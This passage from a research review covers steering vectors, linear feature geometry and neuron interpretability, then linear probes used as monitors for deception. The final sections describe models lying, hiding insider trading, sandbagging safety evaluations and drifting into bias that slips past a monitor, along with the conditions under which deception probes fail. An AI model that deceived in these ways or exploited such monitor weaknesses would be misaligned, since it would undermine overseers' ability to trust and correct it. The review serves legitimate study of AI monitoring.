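where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of each group's positions along s. Linear classifiers could separate the two groups even in a dataset that was hard to steer, which might suggest that the behaviour was readable but not controllable. However, Braun measured this separation on the same 1,000 activations used to train the classifiers. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a linear boundary can separate 1,000 points with almost any labels, so only held-out examples could show that the behaviour was readable.

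Braun also built vectors from seven kinds of prompt, some with instructions or worked examples. Cosine similarities between vectors for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, but no kind of prompt was consistently better, and the same datasets tended to be easy or hard to steer with all of them. The vectors differed partly because the activations came from different positions in the text. Still, if quite different vectors steer about equally well, we cannot tell from successful steering which of them, if any, is the model's direction for the behaviour.

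Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that a shorter version of this work, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, covers only one model, one steering method and multiple-choice questions. One possible cause of the disagreement between differences is that a single average combines several topics. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to split these averaged vectors into components. The components changed the output more consistently across prompts than the original average did, though part of the improvement came from filtering out poor candidates.

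### Two explanations for the variation

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, propose a geometric reason why the same vector helps with one input and fails with another. Suppose r is the activation for some input, and r_c is the activation for a fluent output that expresses the desired concept. The ideal shift for this input is d = r_c − r, which forms the axis of an imaginary cylinder. A vector v estimated from other inputs will rarely point exactly along d, so we can split it into two parts:

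v = v_axis + v_⊥, where v_⊥ is perpendicular to d.

According to the hypothesis, v_axis moves the output towards the concept, while v_⊥ can help or hinder this depending on its direction around the axis. Gao and colleagues call the ranges of directions that help "sensitive sectors".

They argue that we cannot work out these sectors from d, because different combinations of concepts can produce the same shift. In two dimensions, for example, a shift of (1, 1) could be the sum of concepts at (1, 0) and (0, 1), or come from a third concept at (1, 1). Two inputs could therefore have the same axis but respond differently to the same v_⊥. The length of v_⊥ is easy to calculate, so average effects may be predictable even when individual ones are not.

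Gao and colleagues tested the hypothesis on 100 concepts, mainly in two small chat models. When they shrank v_⊥, the concept appeared only at higher strengths, but the text also stayed coherent at higher strengths. Inputs with similar ideal shifts did not need similar strengths (correlation −0.034). Both results fit the hypothesis, but other explanations are possible. Shrinking v_⊥ also shortens the whole vector, which could by itself explain why the concept needed a higher strength to appear. The correlation could also be absent because the outcome depends on something else that d does not capture, such as how later layers process the change. Maps of the outputs around individual inputs provide more direct evidence, because the helpful and unhelpful regions stayed in roughly the same place as the strength increased. However, Gao and colleagues made these maps using vectors they had optimised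 to produce the target output.

*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests that many vectors for concepts such as correctness strengthen whichever answer already has the higher probability in the model. In Gemma-3-4B, a vector built to favour correct answers did so when the correct answer was already the likelier one, but otherwise favoured the wrong answer. The steering result comes from one small model and two sets of questions. If it holds more widely, researchers could use a model's probabilities before steering to predict which examples will shift the wrong way.

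### Good detectors that steer badly

*AxBench* (2025) compares methods for detecting and steering 500 concepts in Gemma-2 models. It scores each steered output from 0 to 2 by combining three ratings from a language model, which judges whether the output expresses the concept, follows the instruction and is fluent.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
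| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The probe and the difference of means were almost equally good at detection, but the difference of means scored more than twice as high on steering. This fits the earlier distinction between probe weights and offsets. On steering, both scored far below asking for the concept in the prompt (0.894) and LoReFT (0.741), a form of fine-tuning that trains a small edit to the activations.

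The comparison put the autoencoders at a disadvantage. The researchers chose a dictionary entry for each concept by its automatically generated description, which could be inaccurate. When they instead chose the entry by its performance on labelled examples, the AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. For the smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, they also had to steer the chat version with autoencoders trained on the base version.

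*Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) reports a sharper contrast between detection and control. The researchers asked each of seven models, with 117 million to 7 billion parameters, 500 trivia questions and trained probes to predict which answers would be wrong. They then took the difference between the mean activations for right and wrong answers and added it to the models' activations at six strengths, three in each direction. This corrected no wrong answers in any model at any strength.

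Steering clearly failed to correct answers, but the probes had only modest success at detection. Their AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.73, and in the five larger models, the probability the model assigned to its own answer was a better predictor. Correcting an answer also requires more than a direction for truth. If a model has never learned who wrote a book, steering it towards truthfulness can't supply the name. A fairer test would use only questions that the model can answer correctly with a different prompt, or check whether steering makes the model answer "I don't know".

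A rate of exactly zero is surprising, because Qwen2.5-7B answered about 180 questions wrongly and even random changes to its answers might have corrected a few. The vector may therefore have barely changed the answers, or damaged them. Roy and colleagues added it at one layer and only at the last position before the answer, and they accept that a different intervention might work. Knowing how many answers changed at all would help distinguish a weak intervention from a direction the model doesn't use.

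### Looking for the concept inside the vector

*Behavior Is Not Representation* (Shukla, 2026) tested whether steering vectors contain the concepts they are named after. It used a sparse autoencoder to break each vector into dictionary entries, then checked whether the entry for the intended concept was among the top 20. Across 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers of Gemma-2-2B, the entry was in the top 20 in at most 0.4 percent of cases. None of the 20 combinations of method and layer did significantly better than chance. The vectors with the largest effects on behaviour, which Shukla trained by gradient descent, were nearly perpendicular to the entries for their concepts.

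This is good evidence against treating a steering vector as equivalent to the dictionary entry with the same name. It is weaker evidence that the vector does not represent the concept, because the autoencoder may be at fault in several ways:

- **The label may be wrong.** Many of the concepts came from *AxBench*, where choosing entries by their descriptions gave much worse detection than choosing them by their performance.
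- **The vector is an unusual input.** Autoencoders learn to rewrite whole activations, not differences between them. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Mayne and colleagues, who found that steering vectors also contain negative amounts of features, which these autoencoders cannot express. For example, a vector for formality may work partly by subtracting slang, but the autoencoder can only report features that are present.
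- **The dictionary may lack the concept.** In the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues, even the best autoencoder recovered only 43 percent of the known features.

A positive control would help separate these explanations. Researchers could build a steering vector from texts in which a particular dictionary entry is active and check that the test recovers that entry. They could also run the autoencoder on the activations before and after adding the vector, rather than on a bare difference. If the test passed both checks and still failed to find the named concepts, Shukla's conclusion would be much stronger.

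### Controls for a steering claim

The easiest control is a random vector of the same length, which tests whether any disturbance of that size has the same effect. In *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), a score for explaining by analogy stayed at about 3.22 with random vectors and rose to 3.94 with the analogy vector. As with erasure, this control is fairly easy to pass.

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) compared steering vectors with random vectors and two stricter controls, across seven behaviours in four models. One control used vectors built from the same examples with shuffled labels, which keep the typical variation in the activations but lose the contrast between the answers. The other used vectors that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text as much as the real vector did. The real vectors changed behaviour substantially more than the random vectors or either control.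 This is some of the best evidence that steering can depend on the vector's particular direction.

Comparing a vector with vectors for other concepts tests whether its effect is specific to the concept it is supposed to represent. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) required a vector for Paris to make words about Paris more likely relative to words about Tokyo, a vector for Tokyo to do the reverse, and random vectors to do neither. A vector that just made the model write about cities would fail this test.

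Their results also depended heavily on the layer and strength. With one fixed setting, the share of concepts that passed varied between 25 and 88 percent across five sizes of the Qwen3 model. When they chose the setting on some concepts and tested it on the others, the share was between 71 and 100 percent. They expressed strength as a fraction of the activation's length, because adding the raw vector changed the activations by 12 to 27 percent, depending on the model. Larger models had seemed easier to steer, but that trend disappeared when they corrected the units, the measure of the effect or the choice of setting.

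Choosing the best steering strength after seeing the results is similar to excluding the question's own words from an analogy test. The offset method usually returned one of those words, and the exclusion rule hid that failure. A steering vector often does too little at low strengths and produces garbled text at high ones, and reporting only the best strength hides both failures. Either choice may be sensible for someone who wants a working tool, but part of the success then comes from the search rather than the vector. Choosing the strength afterwards is worse in one respect, because the choice depends on the test results and can turn noise into an apparent effect, whereas programmers fix the exclusion rule before they see any answers.

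Choosing the best of many settings can make a useless vector look effective. Suppose a vector does nothing, and we measure its effect at 14 strengths, the number used in *AxBench*. If each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best result will average about 1.7 points above zero. Searching 32 layers as well gives 448 settings and raises that average to about 3 points, though the real inflation would be smaller because neighbouring settings usually give similar results. *AxBench* avoids this problem by choosing the strength on half of the instructions and scoring the outputs on the other half. A further check, suggested by Linzen's baselines for analogies, is to run the same search over layers and strengths with random vectors.

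Side effects also need to be measured on separate data. Raj chose steering strengths that lowered the models' scores by at most one percentage point on three tests of knowledge and reasoning, then repeated the measurements on new questions. Only 37.5 percent of these settings still had the intended effect and stayed within the limit. With a limit of three points, 72.7 percent did. Even those settings could harm abilities that the three tests didn't cover, and the effects did not always carry over from multiple-choice questions to free writing. Yuan and Vlachos add that side-effect tests should include tasks with the same possible answers as the target task. A trivia quiz would not have exposed their vector's bias, because "contradiction" is never one of the possible answers.

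A prompting baseline shows whether steering is useful, since a vector can pass all the other controls and still work less well than a sentence of instructions. Prompts can also help show whether the model uses the direction without an added vector. Researchers could prompt for the behaviour, check whether the activations move along s, and then remove that movement. If this makes the prompt less effective, and removing an equally large movement in another direction does not, then the model was using something along s to follow the instruction.

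## Why concepts often form directions, and when they do not

Steering vectors have the intended effect on some inputs and the opposite effect on others. The offsets between related words are similar from pair to pair for inflection, such as singular to plural, but hardly similar at all for most kinds of meaning. Nobody programs this partial linearity into a network. The most complete explanation of it is for word vectors, where it follows from how often words occur together.

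### From word counts to parallel offsets

Word2vec and GloVe learn vectors whose inner products approximate a statistic of the training text, usually a version of pointwise mutual information:

PMI(i, j) = log [P(i, j) / (P(i)P(j))]

Here P(i, j) is the probability that words i and j appear near each other, and P(i) and P(j) are their overall frequencies. The PMI is positive if the words occur together more often than they would by chance.

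Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, discuss the condition that makes offsets parallel. Suppose "beard" is four times as likely to appear near "king" as near "queen", and also four times as likely near "man" as near "woman". If the two ratios match for every word c, and not just for "beard", the four vectors form a parallelogram:

1. Take the logarithm of both ratios. The overall frequency of c cancels, which leaves PMI(king, c) − PMI(queen, c) = PMI(man, c) − PMI(woman, c).
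2. Replace each PMI with the inner product that equals it. This gives (king − queen)·c = (man − woman)·c.
3. Since this is true for every c, the difference between the two offsets is perpendicular to every word vector. If the word vectors span the whole space, only the zero vector has this property, so the offsets are equal.

In this ideal case, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" would equal "queen", and the exclusion rule would be unnecessary. Real vectors are far from this ideal, since Linzen found that at most 2 percent of answers could be right without the rule.

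To explain why the ratios should match, Korchinski and colleagues model each word as a list of yes/no attributes, such as royal or feminine. Each attribute multiplies the probability that two words occur together by its own factor, whatever their other attributes are. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. Each word's vector is then a constant plus a fixed contribution from each attribute, so changing one attribute always adds the same offset. Without the logarithm, the parallelograms are accurate only if the attributes have weak, similar effects and the vectors have few dimensions. Extra dimensions encode products of attributes, so the contributions no longer simply add. On Wikipedia text, vectors built with the logarithm did better on analogies, as the model predicts.

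The model also explains an odd earlier result, that analogies still work after researchers remove from the data every co-occurrence of a masculine word with its feminine counterpart. Gender affects how often "king" and "queen" occur with thousands of other words, so deleting a few entries barely changes the offset.

Other derivations start from the same statistics. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) proves that if the vectors reproduce the statistics exactly, the squared distance between words x and y falls linearly as PMI(x, y) + log P(x, y) rises. For "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" to form a parallelogram, this sum must be the same for "king" and "queen" as for "man" and "woman", because opposite sides are equally long. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation* (Allen, 2022), which builds on a 2019 paper by Allen and Hospedales, gives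 "man" + "royal" = "king" as an example. The addition works if "man" and "royal" together predict the same neighbouring words as "king" does, and if "man" and "royal" occur independently of each other, both in general and near any given word.

These derivations explain why Levy and Goldberg could solve analogies with simple word counts. The counts already contain the parallelogram. A parallel offset inside a language model could likewise come from regularities in the training text.

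### Why language models might have directions too

In a language model, the log odds between two possible next tokens, y and y′, are a weighted sum of the final activation h, with weights that come from the tokens' unembedding vectors u:

log [p(y) / p(y′)] = (u_y − u_y′)·h

If switching a text from English to French multiplies the odds of "roi" against "king" by the same factor in every context, the shift in h must always have the same component along u_roi − u_king. The shift can still vary in directions that don't affect these odds. In 2024 Jiang and colleagues argued that next-token prediction, together with gradient descent's bias toward certain kinds of solution, leads to linear representations.

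Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that concepts form directions because of the model's architecture. The output layer multiplies the activation by a fixed matrix, and so do attention heads when they copy information from one position to another. They prove that if the same weighted sum w·h recovers a feature in every context, the information it uses must always lie along w. But the theorem assumes much of what it is meant to explain, because it starts with a feature that one weighted sum can read in every context. Lampinen and colleagues' "factuality" direction reversed during a conversation, so it doesn't meet that condition.

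Their experiment is more informative. They trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, where the answers wrap around like hours on a clock, and replaced the usual linear output layer with a small non-linear network. The model answered about 95 percent of held-out questions correctly, but a linear probe on the same activations was right only about 20 percent of the time, compared with about 1 percent for guessing. With some other random starting points, the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded too. Training alone therefore doesn't guarantee linear structure, at least on this task, and a linear output layer probably encourages it.

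Saurez and colleagues also predict that the activation for the word "France" gives the direction for indirect mentions such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". They tested this on countries, animals, cartoon characters and emotions in LLaMA3-8B. In 86 to 98 percent of attention heads, depending on the subject, the word's activation was closer to those for mentions of its own class than to those for mentions of other classes, so the directions are partly independent of wording. But "France" and "Eiffel Tower" also occur in similar texts, which could produce the same result.

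### Circles, magnitudes and curves

No constant offset v can represent "one day later" for the days of the week. Seven steps lead back to the same day, so 7v = 0 and v must be zero. In 2024 Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange both the days and the months in circles. If the days were evenly spaced on a perfect circle, each would be about 51 degrees further around than the one before.

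A linear probe can still detect a single day on this circle without error. The weights (1, 0) give Monday a score of 1, Tuesday and Sunday 0.62, and the other days less than zero, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Monday. Similar probes can detect the other six days. A researcher could wrongly conclude that the model has seven separate features, when it has one two-dimensional feature.

The mistake shows up when we steer by adding Monday's vector to Thursday's, which moves the point from (−0.90, 0.43) to (0.10, 0.43). The new point is halfway between the directions of Tuesday and Wednesday, and less than half as far from the centre as the point for any day.

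Engels and colleagues tested whether models compute with the circles by asking questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they moved the activation to a different day's place on the circle, and the answers changed to match. This test matters because text statistics alone can produce a circle. If the PMI of two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year, the main dimensions of the PMI table are sine and cosine waves, which together trace a circle.

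Circles are compatible with the idea that activations are sums of features, as long as a feature can have two dimensions. Csordás and colleagues (2024) found a stronger counterexample by training small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to repeat what they had read. The smallest networks stored each item at a different scale, much as the number 0.372 can store the digits 3, 7 and 2. No threshold on this number can detect a 7 in second place, because 0.372 and 0.472 both have a 7 there, but 0.412, which lies between them, does not. Changing items at the learned scales changed the output as expected, so the networks did use this code. Larger networks learned linear codes instead, and the result doesn't show how often language models store items by scale.

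*The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) gave Llama-3.2 a list of numbers drawn from a bell-shaped distribution and studied how the model represented the mean and spread. As the mean increased, the activations followed a curve. Moving an activation in a straight line from one mean to another took it off the curve and also made the model's predictions more spread out. Moving it along the curve changed the mean with little effect on the spread.

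They also predicted the activation for each combination of mean and spread by adding a shift for the mean to a shift for the spread. This worked near the starting point but got worse when both changed a lot, so the two quantities are not simply separate curved features that add together. The setting is artificial, and we don't yet know whether beliefs about less numerical matters have similar shapes.

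### Storing features is cheaper than reading them

A sum of feature directions needs more dimensions if the features must be recovered using weighted sums. In the proof by Garg and colleagues, the number of dimensions depends on the total number of features, m, and the number active at once, k. The table shows how this number grows when m is one million. It leaves out constant factors, so the growth along each row is more meaningful than the numbers themselves.

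| Requirement | Dimensions, up to a constant | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough for non-linear reading | k log(m/k) | 115 | 216 |
| Necessary for linear reading | (k²/log k) log(m/k) | 500 | 1,445 |
| Enough for linear reading | k² log m | 1,382 | 5,526 |

Going from a million possible features to a trillion only doubles the figure in the last row, so a network can have far more linearly readable features than dimensions. Increasing k, the number of features active at once, has a much larger effect, since doubling it quadruples the same figure.

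For the upper bound, Garg and colleagues use the same vector to store and read each feature. They choose vectors so close to perpendicular that each active feature changes the reading of any other feature by less than ε/k, where k is the number of active features and ε is the largest acceptable error. The total error therefore stays below ε.

The proof of the lower bound uses an m-by-m table of how strongly each probe responds to each feature. Values should be near 1 on the diagonal and near 0 elsewhere. With too few dimensions, any large group of features must include a pair that interferes noticeably. This makes interfering pairs so common that some probe must respond to at least 2k other features. At least k of these shift the probe's reading in the same direction, and if those k are active together, the error exceeds ε.

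Both linear bounds cover the worst case, in which the probes must work for every combination of k features. On ordinary text, positive and negative errors partly cancel. If their signs are random, 100 errors of equal size add up to about 10 times one error instead of 100 times, so a network may need fewer dimensions than the bounds give. Its probes could then do well on typical text but fail on an unusual combination of features.

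The proof also weakens arguments based on the angles between features. Each probe vector has to be nearly perpendicular to the other features' representation vectors, but the representation vectors can be far from perpendicular to each other. Making them nearly perpendicular is only one way to make features readable, so finding them at other angles is no evidence that the features interfere.

### Are single neurons enough?

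A neuron here is one unit of a feed-forward network. It computes a single number from the activation, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to what later layers receive. Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons each seemed to respond to unrelated things. In 2023 an OpenAI project judged about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

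Evidence from 2026 is much more favourable to neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) reported that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with sparse autoencoders. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimated that about 90 percent of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative values separately. Some jobs that seem unrelated have a common history. For example, one neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". The estimate comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata warns that it depends on the cutoff for ignoring weak responses and on what counts as one job.

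In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron values in the expert networks of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through only some of its feed-forward networks. This raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 percent. Written descriptions of neurons predicted with 95 percent accuracy whether the neurons would respond to a passage, although the comparison was with random text, which is fairly easy to distinguish from passages that activate a neuron. The researchers accept that some neurons have multiple unrelated functions.

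inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models with the same 2.9 percent limit. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. A short description of each neuron may therefore still leave a very long description of how the model handles one word.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds both to a question about password-cracking software and to one about the Gospels. In both cases it makes "John" more likely, as in the program John the Ripper or the apostle John. In the cases sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

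Some researchers doubt that this changes much. Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of top models, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture.

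The findings have only limited bearing on claims about directions, because the output of a feed-forward network is always a weighted sum of fixed vectors, one per neuron, even if the network's weights are random. The findings add evidence that few of these vectors matter at a time and that people can often describe them. This makes neurons a serious alternative to a trained dictionary, but it doesn't show that truth or deception corresponds to one neuron or one direction.

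Individual neurons can also be clear when the activations that pass between layers combine many features. In the largest Gemma 3 model, the 286,000 neurons needed for a token all add their vectors to an activation of about 5,400 numbers, so nobody could recover all their values from the total. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects features to overlap in these activations but not in the neurons.

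A probe often benefits from combining many neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that selected neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### What would count against the hypothesis

Circles and magnitude codes count against the strong hypothesis that all features are directions, but not against the weak one that some are. Supporters of the strong version can save it by changing what counts as a feature, for instance by allowing features with several dimensions to accommodate circles. If there is no limit on the number of dimensions, the claim becomes empty, because the whole activation space is also a subspace.

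A reply in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish, is that the important property of features is linearity, not one-dimensionality. Features are linear if they combine by addition and a longer vector means a stronger feature. According to the reply, most methods could adapt to features with more dimensions, but it would be "back to the drawing board" if features were not linear.

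This version is testable. To check addition, researchers can measure the shifts from adding one concept to a text, adding another, and adding both. The third shift should be close to the sum of the first two, including on new texts. Sarfati and colleagues' results for mean and spread fail a similar test when the changes are large. To check scaling, researchers can lengthen a feature's vector and see whether the model treats the feature as stronger or as a different one. The small networks of Csordás and colleagues fail this test because they encode an item's position in the vector's length.

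A supporter could reply that the model has linear features, but not ones that match human concepts. Current methods can't easily distinguish such a model from one with no linear features. A researcher can avoid this problem by testing a narrower claim about a specific concept and a number of dimensions chosen in advance.

Some abilities may have no explicit representation. A chess program that searches ahead can prefer one move to another without storing the reason, because the preference comes from the whole search. Similarly, a language model's tendency to pursue a goal could come from many small rules, with no variable that stands for the goal. It would be one sign of this if patching the whole activation transferred the behaviour from one run to another but patching any small subspace did not, even on inputs similar to those used to find the subspace. A poor search method would give the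 same result, so the researcher would first need to show that the method can find a small subspace in a network known to have one.

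## Linear probes as monitors for deception and misuse

A monitor checks a model while people are using it and raises an alarm when the model seems to be lying, or when a user seems to want help with something dangerous. Using a linear probe as a monitor takes little extra compute, because the model computes its activations anyway and the probe only adds a weighted sum. A probe might also catch a lie that can't be detected from the text. It can be a useful monitor even if the model doesn't use the direction it reads, as long as it keeps working on inputs unlike its training data and flags so few harmless cases that someone can look into every alarm.

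### A probe trained on instructions to deceive

In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published a deception probe that many later studies use as a baseline. They wanted to detect an intention to deceive rather than false statements as such. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe the method:

1. Take a true statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth".
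2. Insert it twice as the model's reply, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one.
3. Discard the last five tokens of the reply, so that the sentence could still turn out true or false.
4. Train a linear probe on the activations of the remaining tokens to tell which instruction came before them.
5. To score a new reply, average the probe's scores over its tokens.

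Both versions of the reply contain the same words, so the probe can learn only from how the instruction changed the activations. That change might reflect an intention to deceive or the adoption of a role.

The probe's AUROC was above 0.96 on tests for behaviors such as hiding insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a safety evaluation), even though these situations look nothing like the training data. When Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set the probe to flag only 1 percent of ordinary replies, it missed only 4 percent of the deceptive replies in one dataset, as Shire and Kim (2026) note in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. However, it sometimes flagged completely honest replies, and in follow-up work Parrack and colleagues found that probes of this type often flag fiction and role-play.

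### Other kinds of lie

Later in 2025, Kretschmar and colleagues released Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest replies that four open models wrote. A reply counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says when it has no reason to lie, which excludes honest mistakes. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes trained on honest and dishonest instructions were close to guessing on most of the benchmark's seven datasets when the threshold was set to flag 1 percent of answers to ordinary requests.

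Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested several kinds of probe on four of these datasets with the model Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. They trained the probes on other collections of honest and deceptive replies and read them at two depths, about 20 and 66 percent of the way through the model. The table gives the AUROC of the ordinary linear probe at each depth. For comparison, the last column gives the AUROC of a probe trained on half of each dataset and tested on the other half.

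| What the model lies about | Probe trained elsewhere | Probe trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Itself, for example whether it is human, on instruction | .76, .84 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender, after fine-tuning to keep this secret | .40, .56 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| The answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question | .64, .31 | .75, .82 |
| Whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question | .14, .13 | .94, .95 |

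The averages are .47 and .93. A probe that could also use products of pairs of numbers in the activation averaged .42, so the added flexibility didn't help. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the probes in the last column read the activation after the follow-up question "Was your last response deceptive?". Those probes may also have learned clues that exist only in one dataset.

The wording of the replies helps explain the AUROC of .13, which is much worse than guessing. In the same dataset for Llama-3.3-70B, 125 of the 139 lies are denials of knowledge, compared with 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. Al Zami and colleagues calculated that a rule that checks only whether the reply denies knowledge has an AUROC of .916. A probe will therefore look excellent or rank most lies below the honest answers, depending on whether it happens to give denials high or low scores.

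Al Zami and colleagues controlled for this by comparing only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer," of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. A probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions scored .936 on the whole dataset when read at the model's middle layer, but .779 on the identical replies. Only 2.5 percent of random directions scored above .733 on these replies. The activations therefore seem to contain some information beyond the wording, but the lies and honest replies answered different questions, which could also explain the .779 score.

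Natarajan and colleagues asked whether better instructions would solve the problem. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, training facts, layer and choice of tokens. The instructions accounted for 70.6 percent of the variation in the probes' scores and the layer for 2.7 percent. On ten deception datasets, training with the instructions of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave an average AUROC of .689, and the single probe that did best on a small validation set averaged .721. Choosing the best probe for each dataset from those aimed at particular kinds of deception gave an average of .797.

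The researchers chose the probes behind the .797 after seeing the test results, so that figure is an upper limit on what a monitor would achieve. Tests on artificial data did suggest that a targeted probe often beats the general one when the kind of deception is known in advance. The researchers recommend that organisations decide which kinds of deception worry them most and choose probes to match. This would work for a known threat, such as a model that hides its mistakes under pressure, but not for a kind of deception that nobody expected.

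### From perfect scores to role-play

Bajwa and Poesio trained five deception probes on Llama-3.1-8B, using the same design of honest and deceptive instructions. On new facts in the training format, three had an AUROC of 1.000. On role-play, where the model plays a character with a reason to lie, none scored above .706.

The same probes did much better on another set of scenarios, AI Liar, where four of the five scored above .95. In AI Liar, as in the training data, the honest and deceptive examples contain identical replies, and only the description of the situation makes a reply deceptive. In the role-play set, the situation is the same for both examples and the replies differ, so recognising deceptive situations does not help a probe tell honest replies from deceptive ones.

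The probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues scored .964 on the same role-play set, so this limit does not apply to all linear probes. Their probe read activations from Llama-3.3-70B, and Bajwa and Poesio suggest that the larger model represents deception more clearly. Scale may not explain the whole difference. Bajwa and Poesio cite McKenzie and colleagues, whose results show a much smaller gain: the same kind of probe for high-stakes conversations scored .887 on an 8-billion-parameter model and .916 on a 70-billion-parameter one. The choice of layer could also have contributed. Bajwa and Poesio chose theirs using only the training data, while Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used deceptive role-play, according to *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*.

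Other evidence also suggests that these probes can transfer. Al Zami and colleagues took a probe trained on instruction pairs and tested it on 1,730 lies and 498 honest answers from Llama-3.3-70B, which the UK AI Security Institute had collected under different prompts. The probe's AUROC was .971.

When a probe transfers badly, the activations may still contain directions that transfer well. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe for Llama-3.1-8B on role-play data. It scored .874 on one insider-trading test, .706 on another and .606 on sandbagging. They then reduced the activations to their 100 main directions of variation and searched for a few that transferred well, still fitting the probe's weights only to the role-play data. With about 14 of these directions, the two lower scores rose to .929 and .832. So the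 original probe had mixed directions that transferred with ones that worked only for role-play.

The search used labelled examples from the new tests, which a developer facing an unknown kind of deception wouldn't have. Yoo and Skapars therefore also asked a language model, given no data from the new tests, to describe each direction and judge whether it would generalise. Keeping only the 19 directions it rated highest raised the scores from .706 to .881 and from .606 to .662.

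*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* gave models personas whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction-trained probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues scored .862 when the true answers came from the ordinary assistant and the false ones from the persona. But in that test, the persona prompt alone was enough to identify the false answers. When true and false answers both followed the same persona prompt, the score fell to .438.

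In another test, the prompt asked for an answer in square brackets, but the correct answer was in round brackets and the wrong one was in square brackets. The same probe scored .170, so it seems to have learned something closer to obedience than to honesty. The researchers then trained a new linear probe on simple facts, including examples in which the system prompt told the model to give a false answer. This probe scored .976 on answers that shared a persona prompt, and at least .900 on the persona tests in all three models they studied. They warn that other confounds probably remain. In Gemma 4, an older probe scored almost perfectly on all three of their tests for specific confounds but only .171 when the answers shared a persona prompt.

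### Deciding what counts as deception

A low score can also mean that the labels are wrong. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, which means trying to give someone a false belief to achieve something.

Deceptive behaviour can be a reflex. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators, but unlike a bluffing poker player, it doesn't act on what it expects them to believe. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may likewise have learned only a response to the name. Smith and colleagues discuss a less obvious case, in which a model learned to summarise loan applications while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The training rewarded a bias against some nationalities, and the model began to describe applicants of those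 nationalities more critically. It might have been planning to fool the monitor or just have picked up a habit. Distinguishing these possibilities requires experiments that change what the model believes about its audience and check whether its behaviour changes too.

Role-play also complicates tests of deception probes. In one widely used test, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach but also described its posture and steady gaze, as if writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked it who was likely to write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. A model that treats the prompt as fiction, like a novelist writing a liar's dialogue, may have no deceptive intention for a probe to detect.

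Prompts can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very difficult to get Gemini to say otherwise. In the role-play test, by contrast, telling the model that it could stop role-playing nearly always made it identify itself correctly. If the first prompt really changed Gemini's belief about itself, its claim to be Qwen was honest, and a probe would be right not to flag it, even if the benchmark counted that as an error.

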